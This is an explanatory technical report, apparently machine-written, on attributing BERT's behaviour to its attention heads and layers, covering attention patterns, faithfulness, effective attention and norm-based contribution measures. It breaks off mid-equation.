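# Attributing BERT's learned behaviour to its layers and attention heads

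## BERT's parts, and what it means to credit one of them

BERT is a language model that turns English text into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Google released it in October 2018. The paper *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed that one network, given a small new output layer for each task, could beat the best existing systems on eleven language tasks. The base version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), most of them in 12 stacked layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and one feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately.

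When BERT labels a film review as positive, all 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks take part in the calculation. Attribution is the attempt to work out what each of them has learned and how much of the decision to credit to it.

BERT-base became the standard test case for this work partly because Google published the weights and the model is small by current standards. Every task also shares the same body, so researchers can compare the same head across tasks. Later researchers also chose it out of habit. For example, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) followed earlier studies in using BERT-base for *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, and they reused the 992 Wikipedia passages that one of those studies had collected.

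### One sentence through the model

BERT's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and fragments. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". The tokenizer also adds a special token, [CLS], at the start of the text and another, [SEP], at the end of each segment. The nine-word sentence "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" becomes eleven tokens.

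Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position and its segment. At this stage the vector for "superb" contains nothing about acting. Any information about context has to come from the layers. Each layer takes in eleven vectors and puts out eleven new ones of the same width.

An attention head starts by multiplying each incoming vector $x_j$ by three learned matrices. This gives a query, a key and a value, each only 64 numbers long:

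$$q_i = x_i W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K + b^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V + b^V$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determine the attention weight, the share that the head gives position $j$ when it updates position $i$:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64}\right)}$$

The weights for each $i$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The division by $\sqrt{64}$ comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design BERT follows. They suspected that large dot products would otherwise leave the function almost flat, making the gradients too small for training. Each head computes 121 weights for the eleven-token sentence, so the whole model computes 17,424. The "bidirectional" in BERT's full name means that it uses positions on both sides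 of a token, whereas the GPT models of the same period used only the text to the left.

The head then averages the value vectors, using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix $W^O_h$ maps the 64-number result back to 768 numbers:

$$\text{head}^h_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\Big)\, W^O_h$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step differently. They joined the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiplied the joined vector by one large matrix, which looks as if it scrambles the heads together. It doesn't. Cut BERT's 768-by-768 matrix into twelve horizontal strips of 64 rows, and each head's numbers only ever meet their own strip. Writing $s^h$ for the 64-number average from head $h$:

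$$(s^1, s^2, \ldots, s^{12})\, W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} s^h\, W^O_h$$

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, use the summed form and note that the two are equivalent; *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) also describes attention as separate projections that are then added. With the output bias included, the whole attention block comes to

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^O_h \; + \; b^O$$

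This equation makes it possible to credit single heads. Each head's contribution to a position is a definite vector, and switching the head off removes that term from the sum. The inner sum splits the contribution further into one part for each source token. Only the bias $b^O$ belongs to no particular head, so anyone giving a full accounting has to choose where to assign it.

The additivity is exact, but only inside one attention block. Two further steps follow in each layer:

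$$x'_i = \text{LN}(x_i + \text{Attn}_i), \qquad y_i = \text{LN}(x'_i + \text{FFN}(x'_i))$$

Adding $x_i$ back in is the residual connection. It lets information pass a block unchanged, so that a block only has to supply a correction to what is already there. LN is layer normalization. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift:

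$$\text{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \mu(u)}{\sigma(u)} + \beta$$

$\sigma$ complicates attribution because it depends on the entire sum, so how much it scales one head's contribution depends on what all the others added. Even if a head outputs the same vector for two sentences, $\sigma$ can shrink it in only one of them.

FFN is the feed-forward block. It widens each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU to each, and narrows the result back to 768:

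$$\text{FFN}(x) = \text{GELU}(x W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward block moves no information between positions, but its nonlinear function combines the contributions of different heads in ways that no sum can separate exactly. The block has about 4.7 million weights, while the layer's twelve heads have about 2.4 million in total, or about 197,000 each. Crediting only heads therefore leaves out two thirds of each layer's weights.

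### Pre-training, fine-tuning and two tasks

BERT's parameters get their values in two stages. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues trained the model on two tasks at once, using unlabelled text from BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words).

One task is filling in masked words. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the original token from the final vector at each picked position. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because mask tokens never occur in later use, and because a model that cannot tell which tokens are genuine has to keep a useful vector for every position.

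The other task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and uses the final [CLS] vector to predict whether the second followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. Each case occurs half the time, and BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy. This was the only pre-training task that used the final [CLS] vector directly, and Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence.

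Fine-tuning is further training on one labelled task. A new matrix $W$ turns the final [CLS] vector $C$ into one logit (raw score) per class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(C\, W^\top)$$

Google's released code also puts a "pooler" layer, a linear map followed by a tanh, between $C$ and $W$. For a two-way task, $W$ has only 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all 110 million existing parameters, usually over three passes through the data. So a head in a fine-tuned model may no longer do what it did after pre-training.

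Much of the research on BERT's parts uses one or both of two classification tasks. In MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), the model is given a pair of sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. For example, "The committee rejected the plan" contradicts "The committee approved the plan". MNLI has 392,000 training pairs. BERT-base scores 84.6% on test pairs from the same genres as the training data ("matched") and 83.4% on pairs from other genres ("mismatched"). Random guessing would get a third right. In SST-2 (the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank), the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. SST-2 has 67,000 training examples, and BERT-base scores 93.5%.

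Classifying an MNLI example usually requires comparing words across two sentences, while a single word such as "superb" can largely determine the label of an SST-2 example. The heads that matter for one task may therefore not matter for the other.

### BERT and newer encoders in 2026

BERT is an encoder, which means it produces vectors and scores and is poorly suited to writing text. Chatbots are designed to generate text, but encoders are still heavily used because they process large volumes of text efficiently. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) describe encoders as the backbone of systems that retrieve documents for chatbots to use. They also mention filtering training text for larger models and scoring answers in reinforcement learning. *NeoMME* (2026) summarizes a comparison of encoders and text-generating models with matched sizes and training data, in which the encoders were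 better at classification and retrieval and the text-generating models were better at generation.

Download figures are further evidence of this. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights, models under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). One small BERT-style encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Automated systems probably download the same files repeatedly, so I read the figure as a sign of what existing software runs on, not a count of users.

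ModernBERT is one of BERT's main successors. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on 2 trillion tokens, and it accepts up to 8,192 tokens of input, compared with BERT's 512. Its base version averages 88.4 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and SST-2, compared with 84.7 for BERT-base. Park and colleagues (October 2026) report 91.0 for UltraBERT. Warner and colleagues noted in 2024 that many retrieval pipelines still used the original BERT. *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) examines why newer encoders trail BERT-based ones in sparse retrieval, a kind of search based on weights for individual vocabulary items.

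Findings about BERT's parts do not transfer automatically to ModernBERT, because several of the relevant details have changed:

| | BERT-base | ModernBERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 22 |
| Layer normalization | after each residual addition | on the input to each block |
| Range of attention | whole input in every layer | whole input in every third layer, a 128-token window in the rest |
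| Masked tokens in pre-training | 15% | 30% |
| Next-sentence prediction | yes | no |

Moving layer normalization matters most for attribution. In ModernBERT, each block normalizes only its own copy of the incoming vector, and the running sum passes from layer to layer without rescaling. BERT rescales the sum after every addition, so the contribution of a head in layer 3 is rescaled 20 times before it reaches the classifier.

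Next-sentence prediction was dropped because it added overhead without improving results. In Devlin and colleagues' own tests on the two tasks above, removing it had lowered development-set accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.9% on MNLI and from 92.7% to 92.6% on SST-2. The best masking rate is less settled. Warner and colleagues chose 30% on evidence that 15% was too low, but Park and colleagues found that when training runs long enough for results to level off, classification does better with lower rates and retrieval with higher ones. The classifier has barely changed. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) still puts a single linear layer on the final [CLS] vector of ModernBERT-large.

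### Three questions about a component

"Head 8-10 is important for sentiment" (layer 8, head 10) could mean at least three things: that the head's output contains information about sentiment, that the head pushes the "positive" logit up or down, or that the decision would change if the head were absent. In practice, one of these can be true of a head when another is false, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

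Holding information is the weakest of the three. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) examined four basic sentence patterns that link a verb to its participants. After the second layer, a linear probe could identify the pattern from the vector of any of the sentence's core words. Attention differed between the patterns mainly in the link between verb and object, so the information was in many more places than the attention differences suggested. Neither result establishes what BERT needs to make a decision, since a vector can carry information that no later component uses, and observing an attention pattern doesn't show that the decision depends on it.

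For the other two questions, it helps to pick a single number to explain, such as the logit $f$ for "positive". On SST-2, the difference between the two logits is often the better choice, because it alone determines the probabilities. Let $z_c$ be the output of component $c$, and let the reference value that replaces it be zeros, an average, or the component's output on another sentence.

The total effect of $c$ is the change in $f$ when we replace $z_c$ with the reference value and recompute everything downstream. It measures what would change without the component. The direct effect is the change in $f$ when the replacement reaches the output only along the residual connections, while every other component keeps its original output. This is the usual precise definition of "what the component adds". The difference between the two is the indirect effect, which the component has by changing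 the inputs to later components.

In BERT, the classifier receives only the final vector at [CLS]. Suppose a head in layer 4 brings information about "acting" into the vector at "superb". This update has no direct effect on the sentiment logit, because the residual path from "superb" ends in a vector that the classifier doesn't receive. Its total effect may still be large, since a head in layer 9 can carry that information to [CLS].

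The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit directly, and a later head adds an extra 0.8 whenever the first is missing, the first head's direct effect is 1.0 but its total effect is only 0.2. Removal experiments measure total effects, so a low score does not show that a head did nothing. Michel and colleagues allow for this by calling a head whose removal does little "redundant given the rest of the model".

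Some methods also aim for completeness, which means that the scores $a_c$ of all the components add up to the output, or to its difference from a baseline value $f_0$:

$$\sum_c a_c = f - f_0$$

If scores are complete, meaning that they sum to the output, one can say that a head supplied, for instance, 12% of a logit. Removing components one at a time does not in general give complete scores. Suppose two heads have outputs $a = b = 1$. If the model takes the larger of the two, removing either head changes nothing, so the scores sum to 0 although the output is 1. If the model multiplies them, removing either head reduces the output to 0, so the scores sum to 2. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude more generally that when components interact, importance is not a property of any one of them. But completeness proves very little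 by itself, since a method that gave the whole logit to head 1-1 and zero to everything else would satisfy it.

An attribution should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Research on BERT carries the same risk, because a head that links verbs to their objects can look like a convincing explanation whether or not any of the model's decisions depend on it.

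Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or the task's correct answers, since an explanation should work for the model's mistakes too. They discuss tests that erase the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's decision changes, or keep only those parts and check whether the decision stays the same. (Kadem and Zheng credit Jacovi and Goldberg with these two measures, known as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they come from earlier papers that Jacovi and Goldberg cite.) Such tests assume that different parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it, and it does not hold in the two-head examples.

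They also expect every method to fail on some input, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful.

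## What attention heads attend to

A head's attention weights for one input form a square table, with one row for each position that the head updates. These tables are easy to extract and plot, so reading them became a popular way to describe what a head does. If a head's largest weights consistently link the same kinds of words, researchers name the head after that link, as in "direct-object head" or "previous-token head".

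Naming a head after what it attends to describes only where the head takes its content from. Much of the debate about attention is over how much more researchers can learn from the weights.

### Heads as untrained parsers

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) scored these names by treating each of the 144 attention heads in pre-trained BERT-base as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is whichever other word gets the largest attention weight. The researchers compared these predictions with Wall Street Journal sentences in which annotations link every word to its governor, the word that governs it grammatically. For example, the governor of an object is its verb, and in "the acting is superb", the governor of "the" is "acting". Linguists also call the governor a "head", but this report uses "governor" to avoid confusion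 with attention heads.

The annotations apply to whole words, but BERT splits about 8% of the words in this text into fragments. Clark and colleagues therefore summed the weights going to a word's fragments and averaged the weights coming from them, so the attention from each word still sums to 1. They ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when picking the word that received the most attention, and they tested each head in both directions, from dependent to governor and the reverse.

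Position alone predicts many grammatical relations, so an attention head's raw accuracy means little without a baseline. Clark and colleagues used the best fixed offset for each relation as theirs. For direct objects, the baseline guesses that the verb is two words to the left, which is right 40.0% of the time.

| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
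| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object and preposition | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The results for determiners and direct objects are hard to explain by position, but some others are much weaker. Each row reports the best of 144 heads in two directions, so a lead of 0.2 points for nouns that modify nouns could easily be luck. The figure for possessives also depends on a scoring choice, because head 7-6 picks out the "'s" while the annotations mark the word before it, and Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct. No single head comes close to parsing a sentence. The best one finds 34.5% of all governors, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word to the right.

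Clark and colleagues then tested coreference, the linking of mentions of the same person or thing. These links are usually longer than grammatical ones. For each mention, they checked whether the largest attention weight from its main word fell on the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. Head 5-4 was right 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention scored 27%, choosing the nearest one with the same main word scored 52%, and a four-step rule-based system scored 69%. A dedicated neural system reached 83% in a roughly comparable test. I find 65% from one head the most surprising result in the paper, because pre-training gave BERT no coreference labels.

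If different heads cover different relations, a combination should do better than any one of them. To measure this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe that scores word $i$ as the governor of word $j$ from the attention weights between them, in both directions:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \big(w_k\,\alpha^k_{i,j} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{j,i}\big)\Big)$$

The probe learns only the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$, while BERT stays frozen. It finds the right governor for 61% of words. A second version lets each head's weight depend on the two words involved, so it can give head 8-11 more weight when one of them is "the". This version reaches 77%, but that score doesn't reflect attention alone, because the probe also receives GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors from an older method.

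A small control network given GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, scores 58%, so BERT's trained attention adds about 19 points. The second probe scores only 30% when the attention comes from a BERT whose layers have random weights.

### Recurring patterns

Most heads have no neat grammatical name. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted them by how their tables look when plotted as images:

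- **Vertical:** every position puts its weight on the same few tokens, almost always [CLS] and [SEP].
- **Diagonal:** each position puts its weight on the previous or next token.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of the two.
- **Block:** in two-sentence inputs, tokens attend within their own sentence.
- **Heterogeneous:** anything else, varying with the input.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 tables by hand, trained an image classifier on them (F1 score 0.86), and applied it to BERT-base models fine-tuned on seven tasks. The heterogeneous type, which they thought most likely to capture grammar or meaning, made up between 32% and 61% of the tables, depending on the task. They call this an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separators, but heads with other types of table could also capture grammar. When they searched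 for heads that link subjects to verbs, the candidates had diagonal tables, since English usually puts the two side by side.

The categories do not seem to be an artefact of human labelling. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) described each of BERT-large's 384 heads by 21 numbers, which give its share of attention at 16 distance ranges, to the token itself, and to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops. They then applied an unsupervised clustering algorithm, which produced four groups that resemble the types above. When they refitted the clusters on random halves of the data, 94% to 96% of the assignments stayed the same.

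A single label per head hides overlaps, however, and an average over many sentences can hide large variation. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, dealt with both problems by testing every head for every role separately. For a role $f$ and a token $t$, they list the tokens that a head with this role ought to attend to, and call the list a sieve, $S$. The sieve for the "local" role might contain the token itself and two neighbours on each side. The score compares the average weight inside the sieve with the average weight over the whole input $I$:

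$$\beta^f_h(t, I) = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\alpha_h(t,s)}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t' \in I}\alpha_h(t,t')}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. Pande and colleagues assign the role only if the head's mean score over 1,000 inputs is significantly above 3 (one-tailed test, 5% level). For a five-token sieve in a 40-token input, a score of 3 means the sieve gets 37.5% of the attention weight.

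They pre-trained their own BERT-base and fine-tuned it on four tasks. On average, 73% of heads had a delimiter role (attention to [CLS] or [SEP]) and only 9% had no role. A mean of 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, ranging from 42% to 89% across tasks. One head in the model for question-answer pairs had eight of the nine narrower roles they tested. "Syntactic head" is therefore often another name for a head that attends to nearby words, a difficulty Kovaleva and colleagues also met with subjects and verbs.

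The labels depend mainly on the choice of 3 as the threshold, because a significance test with 1,000 inputs can detect even a tiny excess over it. Pande and colleagues chose 3 because the mean of all scores was about 2.8. The score also cannot exceed $|I|/|S|$. In an eleven-token sentence, a word in the middle with a five-token sieve can score at most 2.2, even if all of its attention stays inside the sieve.

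### Whether the named heads matter

Kovaleva and colleagues found an early example of heads that seemed to have a clear role but no visible effect on accuracy. They took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that links words to the participants in the situations they describe, and found two heads in pre-trained BERT that put notably high weight on those links. In "He was becoming agitated", for instance, both heads gave "he" a high weight when updating "agitated". Disabling each head in the fine-tuned models, by replacing its weights with equal ones, did not lower accuracy on any task.

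But role and effect agreed for two heads, 4-1 and 2-12. They gave high weights to words that occur in both sentences of a pair, and the models for sentence similarity and for a small inference task relied on these heads. Matching words is a sensible strategy for such tasks, though it falls short of understanding who did what.

A head's attention pattern also gives some information about its importance, but not in the way Kovaleva and colleagues expected. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found almost no correlation (0.015) between surviving pruning and having a heterogeneous pattern. Many of the heads that survived most consistently were diagonal. Guan and colleagues also found diagonal heads essential. They removed one cluster of heads at a time, without retraining, from a BERT-large that answered 82.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 4.6% without the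 diagonal heads, but only to 81.4% without the vertical ones. Because the clusters differ in size, these drops don't show how much an individual head of each type matters.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

A related dispute is whether a high attention weight on an input word, such as "superb", means that the word caused the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it does not. They tested mainly BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads the text in both directions and then combines the resulting vectors in a single attention step.

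"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither held consistently in its tests. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1. The paper also reports a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with both.

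Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this was not enough. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights one example at a time, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to produce alternative weights for all its inputs. The model did so, but its weights were closer to the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found, according to a later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

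Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the BiLSTM's original attention weights carry useful information outside that model. They imposed the weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. This network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and worst with equal weights. The adversarial weights were less useful than the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is not the one true explanation of a prediction, but that the experiments had not ruled it out as an explanation.

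I think both papers are right about what they tested, but neither settles the matter for BERT. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas BERT has 144 heads. Jain and Wallace's results still offer a hint about BERT. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on the Stanford reviews rose from about 0.39 to 0.69. Attention was a better guide to the words when the vectors it combined did not already contain information from neighbouring words, which in BERT is true only at the first layer.

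Clark and colleagues had the more modest aim of finding out what BERT had learned. They considered a head that tracks a grammatical relation an important finding, even if BERT doesn't always use that head for a given task.

### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for longer inputs, infinitely many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same head output, and therefore the same prediction.

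Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 2, and so do (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Judging by the weights alone, a reader would conclude that the head mostly ignores the middle token in the first case and mostly attends to it in the second.

BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so the same thing requires more tokens. Let $a$ be one row of weights over $n$ tokens, and let row $j$ of the matrix $T$ be $v_j W^O_h$, so that the head's output is $aT$. The rank of $T$ is at most 64. If $n$ is greater than 64, there are non-zero vectors $\delta$ with $\delta T = 0$, and for each of them

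$$(a + \delta)\,T = aT$$

The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of $\delta$ must sum to 0. This leaves at least $n - 65$ independent directions. The weights must also stay positive, which they do for a small enough $\delta$ because the softmax never outputs exactly 0. An input of 66 tokens is enough, and one of 100 tokens has at least 35 independent directions.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof ignores where attention weights come from. A head computes them from queries and keys of 64 numbers each, so its table of raw scores has a rank of at most 64. For a one-layer transformer and film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review, all of which needed a table of higher rank than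 the head can produce. They concluded that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, though still not always unique.

This objection limits which other weights a head could have produced. It doesn't rescue the part of the actual weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting that part, and call what remains effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}\,A$$

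Here $\text{LN}(T)$ is the set of all vectors $\delta$ with $\delta T = 0$. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) repeated the pattern count with effective attention on five tasks. On RTE, a small inference task, vertical patterns fell from 27.9% to 11.5% of the tables, and block patterns rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. Three other two-sentence tasks changed in the same way. Much of the heavy attention to [SEP] also disappeared. SST-2 changed less, but any change is odd because most of its sentences have fewer than 64 tokens, and for inputs that short the two kinds of attention should be identical. Padding the inputs to a common length may be the reason.

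Effective attention weights can be negative, so they can no longer be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights both unique and valid as probabilities. Neither method is needed for short inputs. Few newspaper sentences are longer than 64 tokens, so the proof hardly affects Clark and colleagues' results on grammar, but it does affect any interpretation of attention over paragraphs.

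### Mixed vectors in deep layers

Even when the attention weights are unique, they refer to positions, not words. By layer 8, the vector at "acting" contains information from the whole sentence, so a head that attends to it may be using information that came from "superb".

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing with gradients, calculating how strongly each vector inside BERT responds to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, a token's own contribution to the vector at its position had a median share of 30.6%. This share fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. A trained linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input vector, could still identify 93% of the original tokens from the final layer.

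Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same gradient measure to single heads. They used MNLI pairs of at most 64 tokens, which avoids the uniqueness problem. Attention weights closely matched the gradient-based contributions of the vectors that enter a head, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. The weights matched the contributions of the original input tokens less well in deeper layers. After four layers the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. The gradient measure is an approximation, but it agreed so closely with attention in the first comparison that approximation error cannot explain much of the drop in the second.

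When Pascual and colleagues traced contributions back to the input, the familiar vertical and diagonal patterns also faded, and heads of both types drew on much of the sentence. Block patterns survived, but only up to layer 4. The statement "head 8-10 links objects to their verbs" is therefore sound as a description of positions in layer 8, but it does not mean that the head passes on information about the verb alone.

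### Other datasets and newer encoders

Researchers have usually established a head's role on one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that relying on one dataset can be misleading, though they studied individual neurons and directions in BERT's vectors, not attention heads. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may seem to share one concept in one dataset and a quite different concept in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to common datasets each covering only a narrow range of English.

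Clark and colleagues' method is less prone to this illusion because it scores a head on every instance of a relation, not just the most striking examples. But their sentences come from one newspaper. A head that finds 86.8% of direct objects there might do worse on film reviews or chat messages, and this would be easy to check.

Recent work on attention patterns still often uses the original BERT. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) explains the vertical and diagonal types mathematically, treating a diagonal head as an "open gate" that lets each token's own information through. In *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026) score a text's complexity by how much its tokens attend to themselves and to [CLS] in BERT-base, and by how similar the heads are. Given one sentence from a children's story and one from a technical Wikipedia article, with word lengths matched, the score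 ranks the pair correctly 78.5% of the time. They describe the score as a diagnostic measure and not a causal explanation, and the same applies to most evidence from attention weights.

The catalogue of roles needs new tests before anyone applies it to ModernBERT. In the layers with a 128-token window, most positions in a long document cannot attend to [CLS], so a full vertical stripe is impossible there. Local attention would also be weaker evidence of learned behaviour, because the window already imposes part of it.

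## What one layer takes from each word

Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of the attention goes to [SEP], a token with no meaning of its own. Their inputs were mostly 128 tokens long and contained [SEP] twice, so evenly spread attention would have put about 1/64 there. They also calculated how strongly BERT's loss on masked words responds to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the response for [SEP] is very small, so changing how much attention it receives hardly affects the output.

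Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs, and it mostly attends to [SEP] when it updates words other than nouns. The researchers doubted another possible explanation, that [SEP] collects a summary of the text before it for other heads to use, because heads that update [SEP] put more than 90% of their attention on the [SEP] tokens themselves.

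But a head with a weight of 0.9 on [SEP] still adds 0.9 times the vector [SEP] supplies. The no-op explanation therefore works only if that vector is short, and attention weights alone don't show its length.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of what a head adds. Before weighting, position $j$ supplies the vector $f^h(x_j) = v^h_j W^O_h$ through head $h$. The amount it adds at position $i$ is the length of the weighted vector:

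$$\left\|\alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j)\right\| = \alpha^h_{i,j}\,\left\|f^h(x_j)\right\|$$

Suppose a head that updates "superb" gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "acting" a weight of 0.1. If the vector from [SEP] has length 0.1 and the vector from "acting" has length 3, the head adds a vector of length 0.08 from [SEP] and one of length 0.3 from "acting". So "acting" contributes almost four times as much as [SEP], even though it has an eighth of the weight.

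Real lengths also vary widely, from 0.96 to 12.66 in head 2-4, the most variable head. Most of this variation comes from the heads' matrices, because layer normalization has already made the incoming vectors similar in length.

For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length is -0.69, so heads tend to give [SEP] the most weight where its vector is shortest. The correlation is -0.34 for [CLS], -0.25 for full stops and commas, and only -0.06 for all other tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the weighted lengths instead of the weights, special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little. This supports the no-op explanation. It also helps explain the small gradients, because a slight change in an attention weight changes the head's output in proportion to $f^h(x_j)$, so the output changes little when that vector is short.

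Vector length also increases as words get rarer. When words are ranked by frequency, with the most common word at rank 1, the correlation between rank and average vector length is 0.75, while the correlation between rank and attention weight is 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.28. Attention weights are therefore somewhat related to frequency, but looking only at them misses most of the difference between common words like "the" and rarer words like "superb".

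Weighted lengths can be tested on translation, where the correct word matches are known. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and used its attention to guess which German word matches each English word. Picking the German word with the largest weighted length, rather than the largest weight, reduced the alignment error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. In this model, the end-of-sentence token had the large weights and short vectors.

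Length is still a crude measure because it ignores direction, so two long contributions that cancel each other out both count as large. Even after the correction, most of the heads that matter for performance lack an interpretable pattern, according to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020).

### Adding the residual connection and layer normalization

The outputs of the twelve heads then pass through the residual connection and layer normalization. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the measurement to both.

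The residual connection is already a sum, but the standard deviation in layer normalization depends on every term. The trick is to run the model, record the standard deviation $\sigma(u)$ that actually occurred, and treat it as a fixed number. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so for $u = \sum_j u_j$ everything else separates:

$$\text{LN}(u) = \sum_j g_u(u_j) + \beta, \qquad g_u(u_j) = \gamma \odot \frac{u_j - \mu(u_j)}{\sigma(u)}$$

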